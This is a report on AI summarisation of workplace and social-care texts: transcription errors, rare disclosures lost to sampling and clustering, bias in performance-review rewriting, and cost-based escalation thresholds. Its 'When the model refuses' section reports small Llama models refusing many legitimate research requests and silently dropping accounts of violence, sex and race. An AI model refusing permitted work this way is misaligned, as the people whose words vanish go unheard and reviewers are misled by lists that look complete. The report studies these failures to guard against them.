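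The models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026. The researchers suspect that larger models may not solve the problem, but comparing 3 billion parameters with 8 billion is weak evidence for that. They chose small models because the agreement protecting the interviewees required them to keep the data on secure machines. An employer that won't send harassment complaints to an outside company may also end up using a similarly small model.

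### AI notes in social work

Social workers now use software that records a conversation, transcribes it and drafts the official record. Parker reports that 85 local authorities were using one such tool in 2025. These records can contain transcription errors as well as summary errors, but they show what happens when AI-written accounts of people's lives enter everyday use.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published its study of these tools in February 2026. According to CASCAIDr (2026), a social care advice organisation, the researchers interviewed 39 social workers and managers across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland. One of the researchers, Oliver Bruff, described the findings at an event for which there is a transcript, CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*

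In the most alarming error, a draft record described symptoms of suicidal ideation that nobody had mentioned in the conversation. In the case Bruff described, the social worker noticed the passage and removed it before the record went onto the council's system, but CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page by a Christian charity, gives the impression that such warnings reached official records.

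Other drafts had the wrong emphasis. In one of Bruff's examples, the document covered the weather or someone's pets when the important matter was that the parents were arguing intensely and the child was distressed. This resembles the car park complaint. The weather details may well have been accurate, in which case an accuracy check would have passed them. One social worker called the language her tool used about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it.

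The interviewees were still mostly enthusiastic. Some said they spent half as long on documents, and some could finish work at a normal hour for the first time in years. Others saved only two or three minutes here and there. Many felt more present in meetings because they no longer had to type. At the same event, the head of social work in Dumfries and Galloway said a pilot there had saved staff up to nine hours a week.

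Some evidence suggests that the tools also reduce omissions. The British Association of Social Workers' *Social workers risk legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports that some interviewees valued the software for recording information "they might otherwise forget". A fair comparison has to include what a tired person leaves out of notes written from memory two days later. Parker accepts that a tool, used responsibly, may produce notes as good as a stretched social worker's own, or better. The interviews can't settle which are better because they include no count of errors in either kind of record.

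Everyone agreed that the social worker should check the draft, but they hadn't settled what checking involves. Some interviewees spent two minutes looking for glaring errors, while others checked line by line and saved no time. None of them thought errors were getting into their own records, but some had seen apparent errors in their colleagues' work, so they can't all be right. Councils rarely know how many errors remain, because their evaluations tend to measure the time saved.

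The public seems to care about the check as well. Meers, Leishman and Salter (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, randomly gave carers one of three accounts of a care assessment, in which the social worker took notes by hand, used AI and checked the result, or used AI with no mention of a check. Opinions were much lower when no check was mentioned. Carers rated checked AI notes above handwritten ones on whether the council had enough information to be fair, but below them on privacy and on whether the council treated the client as a person. The carers were judging a story, so their answers show what people expect from a check but can't show whether one works.

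Uncorrected errors may end up in court documents. Hilborne (2026), in *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”*, reports a warning that the tools are affecting the integrity of documents in the family courts. A judge who reads a record months later can't find out from the software why it mentions the weather but omits the arguments.

### Rare comments among thousands

Organisations often want one summary of many texts, such as the main themes in a staff survey. Suppose 4,000 employees leave comments, three of these are disclosures, and the tool reads a random 400 to save money. Each disclosure has a 90% chance of falling outside the sample. The chance that the tool misses all three is about

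$$0.9^3 \approx 0.73$$

Sampling is a good way to learn what most people think, but it is almost useless for finding something that only three people wrote. The tool would need to read about 2,500 comments to have a 95% chance of reading at least one of the three, and over 3,900 to have the same chance of reading all three.

A tool that reads every comment avoids this problem but can still lose the disclosures afterwards. Suppose a topic appears in the report only if at least 1% of comments, or 40, mention it. Complaints about the parking barrier may easily reach that number. Three disclosures would fall far short even if they all concerned the same man, and the software might not link them. One employee asks to work mornings, another describes the stockroom, and a third writes that the new starters should be careful. Software that groups similar comments, such as HMRC's survey tool, may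 put each of these in a different group.

For large jobs, the software often works in several stages, summarising batches of comments and then summarising those summaries. If each of two stages kept a particular disclosure half the time, the disclosure would reach the final report one time in four. The usual quality measures don't detect this loss. For example, the 75% reported for the transport department's tool applies to themes, not to individual comments.

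*Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can disappear when software groups the themes it finds. The researchers studied interviews with 21 Black men who had survived firearm violence in and around Washington, DC. Three people read the interviews and agreed on 11 main themes, including masculinity and community violence. The researchers then had two Llama models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, list the themes in each interview. Most runs used short excerpts. A second program clustered the results, and the model named each cluster.

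| | Llama 1B, best run | Llama 8B, best run |
|---|---|---|
| Themes before clustering | 2,997 | 6,968 |
| Human themes matched | 11 of 11 (100%) | 11 of 11 (100%) |
| Themes after clustering | 57 | 45 |
| Human themes matched | 4 of 11 (36%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |

The percentage before clustering may be too high, because software identified matches by measuring how similar two phrases were, and with almost 7,000 phrases to choose from, at least one would probably resemble each human theme. The average across all 118 runs was 71%. The 36% after clustering may be too low, because a theme might still exist inside a group with a different name. In the best run of the larger model, "masculinity" ended up in a cluster called "Racial profiling and police bias", where someone who read only the 45 names wouldn't know to look for it.

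No manager would read 6,968 themes, so some grouping is unavoidable. But these were the main themes of the interviews, and a subject that came up only once would presumably have been less likely to be kept.

### When the model refuses

The two Llama models also refused to produce themes for an average of 44% of requests in a run, even though the instructions identified the work as research. The share varied widely between runs. The models most often refused descriptions of the shootings and other violence. They also refused passages about sex and race, which the original interviews had set out to study, and almost always refused passages containing the n-word, even though the men weren't using it as an insult. For some of the men, the models left out up to 65% of what they had said.

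If the software collects the themes a model returns and discards everything else, including refusals, the final list still looks complete. Zhu and colleagues also found almost no relationship between how much a run refused and how well it matched the human themes. This is probably because the main themes came up many times, so the models found them in the passages they did accept. But an employee writes only one comment in a staff survey, so if the software doesn't process that comment, it misses any disclosure in it.

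The overall refusal rate can therefore be a poor measure of the harm. If a tool refuses 40 of 4,000 comments, the rate is 1%, but those 40 could include the stockroom comment, because it describes a sexual assault. Refusals disproportionately affect people who describe abuse frankly, and compression tends to leave out comments that only hint at it.

These were small models from 2024, and leading models in 2026 probably refuse far fewer requests of this kind. But a separate filter can block a text before it reaches a good model, as the Foreign Office's filter can. An employer can easily check for this by submitting a few frank, invented accounts of assault and counting how many are summarised.

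### Keeping disclosures in view

The most useful change is to check the original texts for disclosures in a separate step before summarising them. Searching the summaries would be too late, because a summary like "requests morning shifts" contains no sign of a disclosure. The instruction could be to check whether the writer may be avoiding someone or in danger, and also whether she describes another person's conduct or wants a change without giving a clear reason.

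Even an imperfect search would help. Suppose it had the same recall (60%) and false-positive rate (about 1.5%) as Llama 4 Scout in the Instagram test. If its errors on the 4,000 staff comments were independent, the chance of missing all three disclosures would be

$$0.4^3 \approx 0.06$$

compared with 0.73 for the random sample. Someone would have to read about 60 false alarms, which might take an hour or two. Indirect disclosures would probably be harder to find, so the real figures could be worse. But the gap is large enough to leave room for that.

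Verbatim quotations help prevent fabrication and changes of tone. A simple program can check whether a quotation appears in the source, but not whether a paraphrase is accurate, and the reader sees the writer's own words, such as "I'm sure he doesn't mean anything by it". Quotations do less to prevent omission, because the model still chooses them. A summary of the car park complaint could accurately quote "I'd appreciate some clarity" and still leave out the walks. A better instruction is to quote every sentence that describes what another person did, which would include the walks. In an anonymous survey, exact words may identify the writer, so the quotations should go to whoever handles disclosures and not appear on her manager's dashboard.

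Links from each point to its source make checking quicker, and Zhu and colleagues provide some evidence that they also expose weak claims. Their software recorded which excerpts produced each theme. For each model's best run, they used this record to check seven themes that the human readers hadn't listed. The excerpts supported three of Llama 8B's themes and might have supported the other four. They supported none of Llama 1B's and might have supported only one. One Llama 1B theme was about gang affiliation, but its most representative excerpts were mainly about injuries and fights.

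A reader who saw that theme without the excerpts might have believed it, particularly about young Black men who had been shot. Readers can't find an omission by following links from the summary, because omitted material has no link, so someone has to start from the original. An organisation could have a person read a random selection of complaints in full before seeing the summaries and note what is missing, which would also show how much reviewers lose when they rely on a summary alone.

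Alessa and colleagues tried 18 ways to reduce changes of framing, over-attention to the opening and false answers about the news, and concluded that targeted methods can work. One method they single out divides a text into three parts and summarises each separately, with a third of the words for each. This would at least guarantee some space for the end of the email about annual leave. Another makes the model less likely to use negative words, to prevent shifts in framing. That may suit product reviews, but in complaints it could remove the words that show something is wrong.

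An organisation can use Rickman's method, for which he has published the code, to help choose a model. Before using a model on live cases, it can take closed cases, change one detail such as the writer's gender, and compare the summaries of the two versions. It should also vary details other than gender, such as job role, because a model might summarise a cleaner's complaint differently from a director's.

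Finally, the summary should state what the software didn't process in full. For the staff survey, it might report that 4,000 comments arrived and that the model processed 3,940, refused 46 and cut 14 short because of their length. These numbers should add up to the total, and the summary should link to each refused or shortened comment. A person should read all 60 in full, starting with the refusals, because aComment being too graphic for the model to process is a fairly good reason to read it.

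## Reading and rewriting performance feedback

A complainant usually writes to someone with more power, whereas a manager writing a performance review has power over the employee, who will normally read it. The manager also writes for the record, because the review may later be needed to justify a bonus or a dismissal. A manager may therefore soften a criticism to keep the peace but still include it in case the personnel department asks next year why nobody raised the problem.

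The wording of performance feedback is hard to interpret for anyone who doesn't know the firm. "Quite good" is often fainter praise from a British manager than from an American one. The meaning of a rating also depends on the firm. *When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026) collected rating distributions from published studies of firms and found that managers rarely use the lowest two of five levels. A 3, officially "meets expectations", can therefore be close to the worst mark anyone gets. *Gender stereotypes, language and performance* (Della Giusta, Jaworska and colleagues, 2026) studied an international services firm that rated employees as not performing, performing or outperforming. None of the 164 employees in the data received the lowest rating.

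The same researchers tried LIWC, a program that counts words in set categories, on the firm's 1,054 written reviews. It found some negative tone in 117 of them, but the five it scored as most negative weren't negative. One called a colleague "smashingly brilliant". That review has 13 words and a negative score of 7.69, the percentage for one word in 13, so the program presumably counted "smashingly" as negative. Another of the five praised someone's calmness under pressure. Two linguists who classified words by how the firm used them agreed well (a kappa of 0.86), although they were looking for assertive and cooperative language, not hidden criticism.

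### One sentence with three meanings

Suppose a review contains this invented sentence:

> "She would benefit from being more mindful of others' time."

A word list would probably score the sentence as mildly positive because it contains "benefit". A language model would recognise it as polite criticism, but the sentence could still mean at least three things.

| What the manager may mean | Facts that would support it |
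|---|---|
| A small habit: her meetings run over | Calendar records, a good overall rating, and a manager who mentions it lightly in person |
| A serious warning: colleagues keep covering for work she hasn't done | Missed deadlines, earlier conversations about them, and a plan for what happens next |
| A reprisal: she has taken up people's time with a complaint | A complaint shortly before the review, no earlier criticism of this kind, and a manager who can't give examples |

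When a manager writes that an employee wastes people's time, more than one explanation may be true. An employee who complains about her manager can also run long meetings. The quickest way to find out what the sentence refers to is to ask the manager whose time she wasted and when. If the manager says she wasted HR's time in March, when she made her complaint, the sentence is about the complaint.

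Software could flag any criticism that doesn't mention a specific event and prompt the manager for an example before they submit the review. It wouldn't need to determine what the manager meant. A retaliating manager might invent an example, but an investigator can check a claim about a missed deadline more easily than a remark about being mindful.

### Patterns in reviews that people write

Vague criticism matters more if some groups receive more of it. Shelley Correll and Caroline Simard of Stanford compared men's and women's reviews at three technology companies and one professional services firm (Slate, 2016). Korn Ferry reports that they examined over 200 reviews, and that 57% of women and 43% of men received vague praise. If about half the reviews were of women, a 14-point gap is near the edge of what chance could produce, so this result alone is only moderate evidence. In Stanford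 Graduate School of Business' *The Language of Gender Bias in Performance Reviews*, Correll says that men learn from critical feedback what they need to do to be promoted, but that women's tends to be vaguer.

Criticism of women can also be more personal. Fortune (2014) published extracts from real reviews in which men received advice such as to go deeper into details. One woman's review gave similar advice but also said, "You can come across as abrasive sometimes. I know you don't mean to". *Bad news for high-performing women* (Royle, 2024) reported a software vendor's analysis of more than 23,000 reviews from 250 American workplaces, which found that managers still described high-performing women as abrasive and opinionated.

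Some of the largest figures on race also come from a vendor, Textio, which sells software for writing feedback and so benefits if employers think their managers write it badly. According to Textio data reported in Fortune (2022), Black women receive 8.8 pieces of unactionable feedback, and women over 40 receive 4.4, for each piece that white men under 40 receive.

A field study by Bohnet, Hauser and Kristal (2025), summarised by Harvard Kennedy School, is better evidence because a software fault created an accidental experiment. The study followed ratings at a multinational financial firm from 2015 to 2018. Managers normally saw employees' self-ratings before giving their own, but in 2016 the fault hid them. Average ratings fell, but the gaps by race and gender barely changed, apparently because managers relied on the previous year's ratings. Among newcomers, who had no previous rating, women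 of colour did about as well as white women and men when managers couldn't see the self-ratings. An AI tool that shows managers last year's review as a starting point could therefore preserve old gaps even if the model itself treats everyone alike.

Studies disagree about which words in performance reviews go with high ratings for men and for women. *Inside the Black Box of Organizational Life* (Correll, Weisshaar and colleagues, 2020) coded 88 language features in reviews at a large American technology company. Managers described men and women as technically able about equally often, but "taking charge" went with the highest ratings only for men. Della Giusta and colleagues found nearly the reverse. As the number of assertive words in a review rose, a woman's estimated chance of the top rating rose from about 0.5 to 0.9, while a man's stayed near 0.5.

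That second result is fragile. It was significant only at the 10% level, and it weakened when the researchers allowed for differences between managers. Their main analysis also treats the 1,054 reviews as separate observations, although each of the 164 employees has only one final rating. When they used one observation per employee, the extra benefit for women did not appear. The two firms may also differ, since the services firm officially valued both assertive and cooperative behaviour. Either way, an employer shouldn't assume that a list of "biased words" from elsewhere fits its own reviews.

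Women may also receive less feedback worth analysing. Nelson, Brewer and colleagues (2023), in *Taking the Time*, examined 33,456 assessments that supervisors made on the spot. The Institute for Gender and the Economy reports that women were less likely to receive meaningful evaluations, whether their supervisor was a man or a woman. Even if software summarises a review accurately, it can't recover advice the supervisor never wrote.

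### What gets lost when software condenses feedback

Disclosures in feedback forms are particularly at risk of being misread because everyone expects the forms to be about performance. An employee might write in her self-assessment, "I've found it harder to speak up on Thursdays since the Leeds trip." A tool that looks for development needs could reasonably return "participation in meetings". That would treat a possible disclosure about what happened in Leeds as a weakness of hers, and her manager might send her on a public speaking course.

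A summary can also make a personal attack look like a finding about someone's work. Suppose five colleagues comment on a new team leader and one writes that she got the job by "having lunch with the right people". A summary might read "some colleagues question her credibility", which hides the fact that only one did. The original comment is better evidence about its writer than about her, and it may be part of a campaign of harassment.

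Instructing the software can reduce both problems. It could separate comments about work from comments about a person's character, body, private life or right to the job, and send the second group to someone outside the team instead of summarising them. It could also look for phrases that date a change to an event, such as "since the Leeds trip". There seems to be no published test of how often current models miss disclosures or attacks in real performance feedback, so an employer would have to check this on old forms.

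### Ratings that fall after a complaint

Retaliation can be invisible in any one review. In this invented file, an employee complains about her manager's sexual remarks in March 2025.

| Review | Rating out of 5 | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 4 | Persistent, and gets answers from people who avoid giving them |
| December 2024 | 4 | Not afraid to ask difficult questions |
| December 2025 | 2 | Would benefit from being more mindful of others' time |

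Software that analyses only the last review detects mild advice and a low rating. If it averages the ratings, it gets 3.3, which looks ordinary. Both methods miss the warning sign, which is the order of events. The earlier and later comments could even describe the same behaviour, which her manager admired until she directed it at him.

If managers tend to stay close to last year's rating, as the Harvard summary suggests, a sudden fall is more informative than if ratings varied freely, but it is still only a reason to investigate. The employee may have a harder job or a new manager, or her work may have got worse. If her work got worse because of the harassment, the rating could be accurate and the employer still responsible for much of the decline.

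Comparisons across the organisation can help. Bias Interrupters' *Tools for Performance Evaluations* (2024) advises employers to check whether ratings fall after employees take parental leave or start flexible working, and to keep figures for each supervisor and department as well as for the whole organisation. The same check would work for employees who have complained. Suppose the ratings of 5% of all employees fall by two or more points in an ordinary year. Among 20 people who complained, about one should have such a fall by chance. The probability of six or more is about 3 in 10,000, assuming the cases are independent. Six such falls would be strong evidence of a problem in the organisation, although any one of them might have an innocent explanation.

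An investigator would then want to know when the manager learned of the complaint, whether notes from before March already mention the problem, and how the manager rated other people who did similar work. A language model could gather this information quickly, but it would need access to both the complaint files and the reviews, which many employers keep apart for good reason. If managers could query the combined records, they could use a tool meant to detect retaliation to find out who had complained. Only the people who investigate complaints should be able to run the search.

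This approach also needs enough complaints to compare. A firm of 30 people with one complaint in three years cannot produce a useful statistic, so someone has to compare the reviews written before and after the complaint.

### Models as judges of performance

Some employers may want a model to give the rating itself. Rilke and Sliwka tested GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, in three settings with progressively better information. They first asked it to rate the chief executives of the large American companies in the S&P 500, one at a time. About 60% received the middle mark. They then told it to put the worst fifth in the lowest category, but it put only 0.2% there. When it rated five executives together, the share rose only to 0.8%.

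The model did better with job applications, which another copy of GPT-5-mini had written to five set levels of quality. It was too generous when it graded them one at a time on an ordinary scale. When it saw five at once and was told the intended distribution, it gave each mark to roughly a fifth of them.

In the last setting, the model had an objective measure. Workers had typed the text from 100 hard-to-read images, spread over ten pages, and the rater saw the result for one page. The rater also knew that the average score for all workers was 42.5%. The model's ratings almost exactly followed

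$$\text{rating} = 20.2 + 0.525 \times \text{score on the page}$$

Since 20.2 is 0.475 × 42.5, the model in effect gave slightly more than half the weight to the page and the rest to the average. A worker who scored 30% on the page would get a rating of about 36. This is sensible, because one bad page may be bad luck. Human raters with the same information were less consistent, and they gave ratings 9.7 points higher when the worker's bonus depended on them, which the model did not do. The model's ratings were on average 8.9 points closer to workers' true scores than the human ratings without a bonus, and 12.6 points closer with one.

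This is good evidence that a model can be less swayed by sympathy than a person, at least when somebody has counted the work. Most managers have no such count of an employee's consideration or leadership, and for those qualities the executive ratings are the better guide. A more capable model might be less reluctant to give low marks, but the study tested only GPT-5-mini.

*From Text to Insight* (2026) compared five models, among them GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with human raters on 744 pieces of written work. The best correlation between a model and a panel of experts was 0.62, against 0.50 for the pooled ratings of ordinary human raters. Even the best model left over 60% of the variation in the experts' ratings unexplained. Newer models were also less prone than the older GPT-4 to the halo effect, in which one good quality raises the marks for everything else. The raters in this study judged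 the work itself, whereas a model that scores a manager's review has only the manager's description of the work, which may reflect a grudge.

*Bias In, Symbolic Compliance Out?* reports 26,000 GPT evaluations of business pitches that were identical except for the founder's name. GPT didn't systematically score minority founders lower. It avoided ranking them last, but didn't make them more likely to win. The study didn't involve employees, but in an appraisal the same pattern could produce polite, middling reviews that protect people from the lowest mark without helping them get promoted.

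In *BiasLab*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, in 12 languages, whether they agreed with general statements about work, and collected 43,200 responses. All ten favoured female over male managers. An employer can't infer from this that a model would treat a woman's review fairly, because a model that favours female managers in general could still call a particular woman abrasive.

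### Drafting and softening reviews

Most companies that use generative AI for reviews use it to polish the same kind of text faster, according to Dellarocas (2026) in *Gen AI Could Fix Performance Reviews—or Make Them Even Worse*. Bloomberg Government's *How to Use AI for Annual Job Reviews While Reducing Bias Risks* (2025) reports that managers at JPMorgan Chase can use an internal chatbot to help with evaluations, but not to set scores or decide promotions. In practice, it is hard to keep the chatbot from affecting scores. At the firm that Della Giusta and colleagues studied, managers agreed on final ratings in a meeting where they discussed the written evidence. If a chatbot makes one employee's review sound warmer, it may influence her score in such a meeting.

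Consider a manager who types this invented note:

> "She missed five client calls between June and September and colleagues had to take them. If it happens again I'll start the formal process."

If the manager asks the AI for something more constructive, it could give him the sentence about being "more mindful of others' time", which leaves out the number of calls, the period and the consequence. The employee may think she has a small habit to correct and be shocked when the formal process starts. The rewrite also weakens the manager's file. If she makes a complaint in October and he disciplines her in November, his honest decision looks like retaliation because the only written record of the problem is a vague remark.

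A rewrite can also make a tentative remark too firm. "I only saw him with the trainees once, but he seemed a bit short with them" might become "He should show more patience with trainees," which presents a single impression as an established fault. Abdulhai and colleagues found that models altered the meaning of essays even when asked only for grammar edits, so a manager might get a change like this without asking for it.

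Asking the software to remove bias may not help. Textio tested an early version of ChatGPT and found that it made the text more formal when asked for less biased feedback, for example by changing "I'm impressed" to "I am impressed". The model also added negative comments about personality more often when the employee had a typically female name. This was a vendor's test of an old model, but the difference between formal and fair wording still matters, since changing "is abrasive" to "exhibits an abrasive communication style" makes the criticism more formal without making it fairer.

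The manager's writing style can also change the draft. *It's How You Ask* (2026) found that models responded differently to prompts with language patterns associated with women or men, across several types of task. In one example, a request for help with a performance review, one phrasing got more complex language than the other. Two managers with the same opinion of an employee could therefore get noticeably different reviews.

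One safer design adds a more positive summary to the criticism without replacing it. *Understanding and Supporting Peer Review Using AI-reframed Positive Summary* (2025) tested a tool that does this for reviewers' critiques. In a workplace, the employee would get the encouragement and could still read about the five missed calls. She might read only the summary, so it should also include any deadline or threatened consequence.

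There seems to be little direct evidence on how often AI rewriting makes a workplace warning unclear. An employer could easily measure it by giving some staff the manager's notes and others the rewritten version, then asking both groups what the employee must change, by when, and what happens if she doesn't.

### Where AI feedback helps

Much of the evidence of benefit comes from education. *AI, Expert or Peer?*, a 2025 study of trainee teachers, coded feedback from a language model, an expert and fellow students in nine categories. The model's feedback scored highest on reference to the assessment criteria, suggestions for improvement, use of the first person and positive tone. All ten of its messages got full marks for using the criteria. Managers who write only general praise, such as "great year, keep it up", could learn from this feedback, though ten messages is a small sample and a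 positive tone isn't always appropriate in a warning.

Length accounts for part of AI feedback's apparent advantage. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) argues that earlier studies often compared long AI feedback with much shorter human feedback. In its own data, longer feedback scored somewhat higher, but the teaching assistant who wrote the most still scored below the model, and one who wrote fairly briefly came close to the best. A manager with 20 reviews to finish may not have time to write at length, so comparing AI with short human feedback is still relevant to employers, even if it is unfair.

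In *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026), scientific reviewers who got AI comments on their draft reviews often called the comments generic, and many ignored them. One objected, "If you're going to tell me 'to be more detailed,' then tell me how." A model that has only the draft can point out a missing example, but the reviewer or manager has to supply it.

People Managing People's *The Performance Feedback Paradox* describes a 2021 study in which AI feedback improved employees' performance, but less once they knew it came from AI. ScienceBlog's *Too much AI in work emails makes bosses seem insincere* reports a survey of 1,100 professionals, who thought AI made messages more professional but trusted supervisors less if they relied on it heavily. Marót and colleagues (2026) quote a Reddit user who wants to know "what my manager thinks of my performance,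 not AI". Hiding the use of AI would be a poor solution, because an employee who later found out would have reason to doubt both the praise and the criticism.

The psychologist Alicia Grandey raises a different objection in HRD's *The one thing AI feedback tools can't account for*. Managers who let software write the feedback may skip thinking about the employee, and so know less when they discuss it with her. This depends a lot on how they use the tool. Dellarocas would have AI gather evidence from everyday work, such as decisions and mentoring, which could give a manager more to think about but would also mean more monitoring of staff. A less intrusive tool would prompt the manager with questions about his own draft, such as which meetings overran and whether he has already told the employee, and leave him to write the answers.

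## Escalation by score: thresholds, errors and costs

Escalation by score usually relies on a threshold, chosen in advance, and every text that scores above it goes to a reader. Setting the threshold too high leaves disclosures unread, but setting it too low sends staff so many harmless comments that the software saves them little work. The right level depends on how expensive a review is and how much harm a missed disclosure causes.

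### Deriving the threshold

Let $p$ be the probability that a text contains a disclosure, $R$ the cost of a review by a person, and $M$ the cost of a missed disclosure. Assume for now that the reviewer recognises every disclosure. A review costs $R$ whatever the text contains. Leaving the text unread costs $M$ with probability $p$, or $pM$ on average. A review is therefore the cheaper choice when

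$$R < pM, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{R}{M}$$

If a missed disclosure costs 600 times as much as a review, a person should read any text with more than a 1 in 600 chance of containing a disclosure, even though nearly all texts near that threshold will be harmless.

Reviewers also miss disclosures. If a reviewer recognises only a share $q$ of them, the threshold becomes $R/(qM)$, so it doubles if the reviewer catches half. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) derives a related rule for an AI model that can pass a task to a stronger one. Passing the task on becomes more attractive when the stronger model is more reliable, when errors do more harm, and when the transfer takes fewer resources.

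The rule is a version of the reject option, which C. K. Chow analysed in 1957 and 1970. This option lets a classifier decline to label a case, with a penalty $c$ that is a fraction of the penalty for an error. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states that, with two labels, the classifier should answer "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above $1-c$, answer "no" if it is below $c$, and decline in between. With $c = 0.2$, the software labels cases without human review above 80% and below 20%. For disclosures, only the lower limit makes sense, because human review matters most when a text almost certainly contains one. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish ambiguity rejection, for cases that could go either way, from novelty rejection, for cases unlike the training data. A complaint in a dialect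 missing from the training data would call for novelty rejection.

Selective prediction is another name for much the same idea. Researchers who use the term usually study how the error rate changes as the software decides fewer cases alone. They call the share it decides alone its coverage. A survey tool that passes 5% of comments to a person has 95% coverage, and an employer would want to know how many disclosures remain in that 95%.

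In learning to defer, developers train the classifier together with the rule for passing cases on, taking account of who will receive the cases. If a benefit office's caseworkers recognise threats well but often miss indirect disclosures, such a system could in principle send those disclosures to a specialist. It would need a record of how the caseworkers and the specialist had judged similar texts, which many organisations don't have.

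### A worked example

Suppose a review takes 10 minutes and an employer considers a missed disclosure as bad as losing 100 hours. The threshold $R/M$ is then 1/600, or 0.17%. The employer receives 10,000 general survey comments, of which 50 contain disclosures. Its filter has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, so it flags about 543 comments, made up of 45 disclosures and about 498 ordinary comments. The precision is only 8.3%, but that is about 50 times the threshold, so the flagged comments are well worth reading. The unflagged comments include five disclosures, a rate of 0.05%, which is below the threshold, so the filter is acceptable.

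With a recall of 60%, the filter would miss 20 disclosures, or 0.21% of the unflagged comments. People should then read every comment, unless the employer can lower the score needed for a flag and catch more disclosures without many more false alarms. At a false-positive rate of 5%, recall would have to reach about 68% before people could skip the unflagged comments.

Complaints are different because disclosures are much more common in them. If 200 of 1,000 complaints contain disclosures, even a recall of 99% leaves two among the 762 unflagged complaints, or 0.26%. Adding up the hours gives the same answers:

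| Texts and filter | Disclosures among unflagged texts | Cost with the filter | Cost of reading everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 comments, 90% recall | 0.05% | 590 hours | 1,667 hours |
| 10,000 comments, 60% recall | 0.21% | 2,088 hours | 1,667 hours |
| 1,000 complaints, 99% recall | 0.26% | 240 hours | 167 hours |

The costs are assumptions, and changing them can reverse the result. Most survey comments take closer to one minute to read than ten. If a review takes only one minute in total, the threshold falls to 0.017% and the employer should read all 10,000 comments, even if the filter has 90% recall. The same is true if a review takes 10 minutes but the cost of a missed disclosure is set at 1,000 hours. If that cost is set at only 20 hours, the threshold rises to 0.83% and all three filters are acceptable. *Removable Defects* (2026) treats the threshold as an economic quantity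 and argues that a system is badly built if nobody can change the threshold when the stakes change.

People may be able to say how many false alarms they would read to avoid missing one disclosure, even though few can express the harm of a miss in hours of work. Cerebral, an American company that provides mental health care online, asked six clinicians, business leaders and data scientists for this number when it built a system to find crisis messages. Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023) report in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* that the group settled on 20. Their formula penalizes false alarms but not reviews of real crises, so the threshold is 1/(1 + 20), or 4.8%.

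The worked example assumes a ratio of 600, but the right ratio can't be derived mathematically. The employer pays for the reviews, while the person who wrote the message suffers most of the harm if nobody reads it, so an employer that sets the ratio without asking staff is likely to set it too low. A single ratio also treats all disclosures alike, although a threat to someone's life tonight is far more urgent than an old insult. This is one reason to always send some categories of disclosure to a person.

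### When the score is confidently wrong

All of this depends on $p$ being accurate. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only if the exact probabilities are known, which is impossible in practice. Developers can check a model's calibration, but with a threshold of 0.17%, even a small error can matter. A comment with a true probability of 0.3% goes unread if the model estimates it at 0.1%. Even the well-calibrated emotion classifier described earlier had an error of about four percentage points, more than 20 times this threshold.

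A model can also be well calibrated on average and badly wrong about indirect disclosures. Suppose it gives each of 10,000 comments a 0.1% probability of containing a disclosure, and ten of them do. Its calibration is perfect overall. But if eight of the ten are among 200 comments that ask for a change of shift without a clear reason, the rate in that group is 4%, which is 24 times the threshold. The model gives those 200 comments the same 0.1% as the ones on canteen prices. The car park complaint could easily be among them. In Shaikh's analysis, such "confidently wrong" predictions are the failure that limits the whole method, since a rule that escalates uncertain cases can't catch them.

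A second model may not catch the first one's errors, because models can fail on the same cases. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) used 28 written cases that the researchers had classed as emergencies. The chatbots gave 23 answers that understated the urgency, all on nine of the cases. In one, a person with a hunting knife had tried to force his way into a neighbour's home and said he would act when released. Llama 4 Maverick described an immediate risk but chose the category for help within 24 to 48 hours. An escalation rule that used only the category would have put this person in the slower queue.

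Disagreement between models can still be a useful trigger for human review. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 judged whether 3,000 items from chatbot conversations involved a crisis. They disagreed on 204 items (6.8%), few enough for a person to read them all. Claude flagged 16.2% of the items and GPT-5 flagged 10.7%, so reviewers would have about 50% more items to read if Claude did the flagging instead of GPT-5. Reviewing only the disagreements may still miss crises that all three models failed to detect.

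*Removable Defects* cites a mathematical result that a model's confidence in its own answer can be the wrong basis for escalation, and concludes that the detector has to be a separate function. The score should therefore at least come from a separate check for disclosures, rather than from the model's confidence in a label such as "rota".

### Letting the model decide

An organisation might let a language model decide when to ask for help, instead of setting a threshold. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, April 2026) tested how eight models make that decision. In the four main tasks, which used records of real human decisions, the models predicted whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would rate higher. A fifth task used moral dilemmas about self-driving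 cars.

Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. In most runs the prompt included a statistic about similar cases, for example that the lender had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers varied this statistic to find the accuracy at which a model switched from mostly escalating to mostly acting.

The switching points varied widely. GPT-5-mini started to act at an accuracy of about 53%, and the smaller GPT-5-nano at about 91%. The smaller of the two Qwen3.5 models switched at 56% and the larger at 81%. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B the estimate was above 100%, meaning that they would escalate more than half the time even if the stated accuracy were 100%. These prompts didn't mention costs, so no switching point was wrong in itself. But an employer that replaced one model with another could get far fewer escalations with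 the same instructions.

The researchers also ran the models without the statistic and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its behaviour. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated overall, with an average estimate of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. However, its estimates were as much as 38 points too low for some types of loan case and as much as 27 points too high for some types of toxic comment. Of the four main tasks, toxic comments are the closest to sensitive text.

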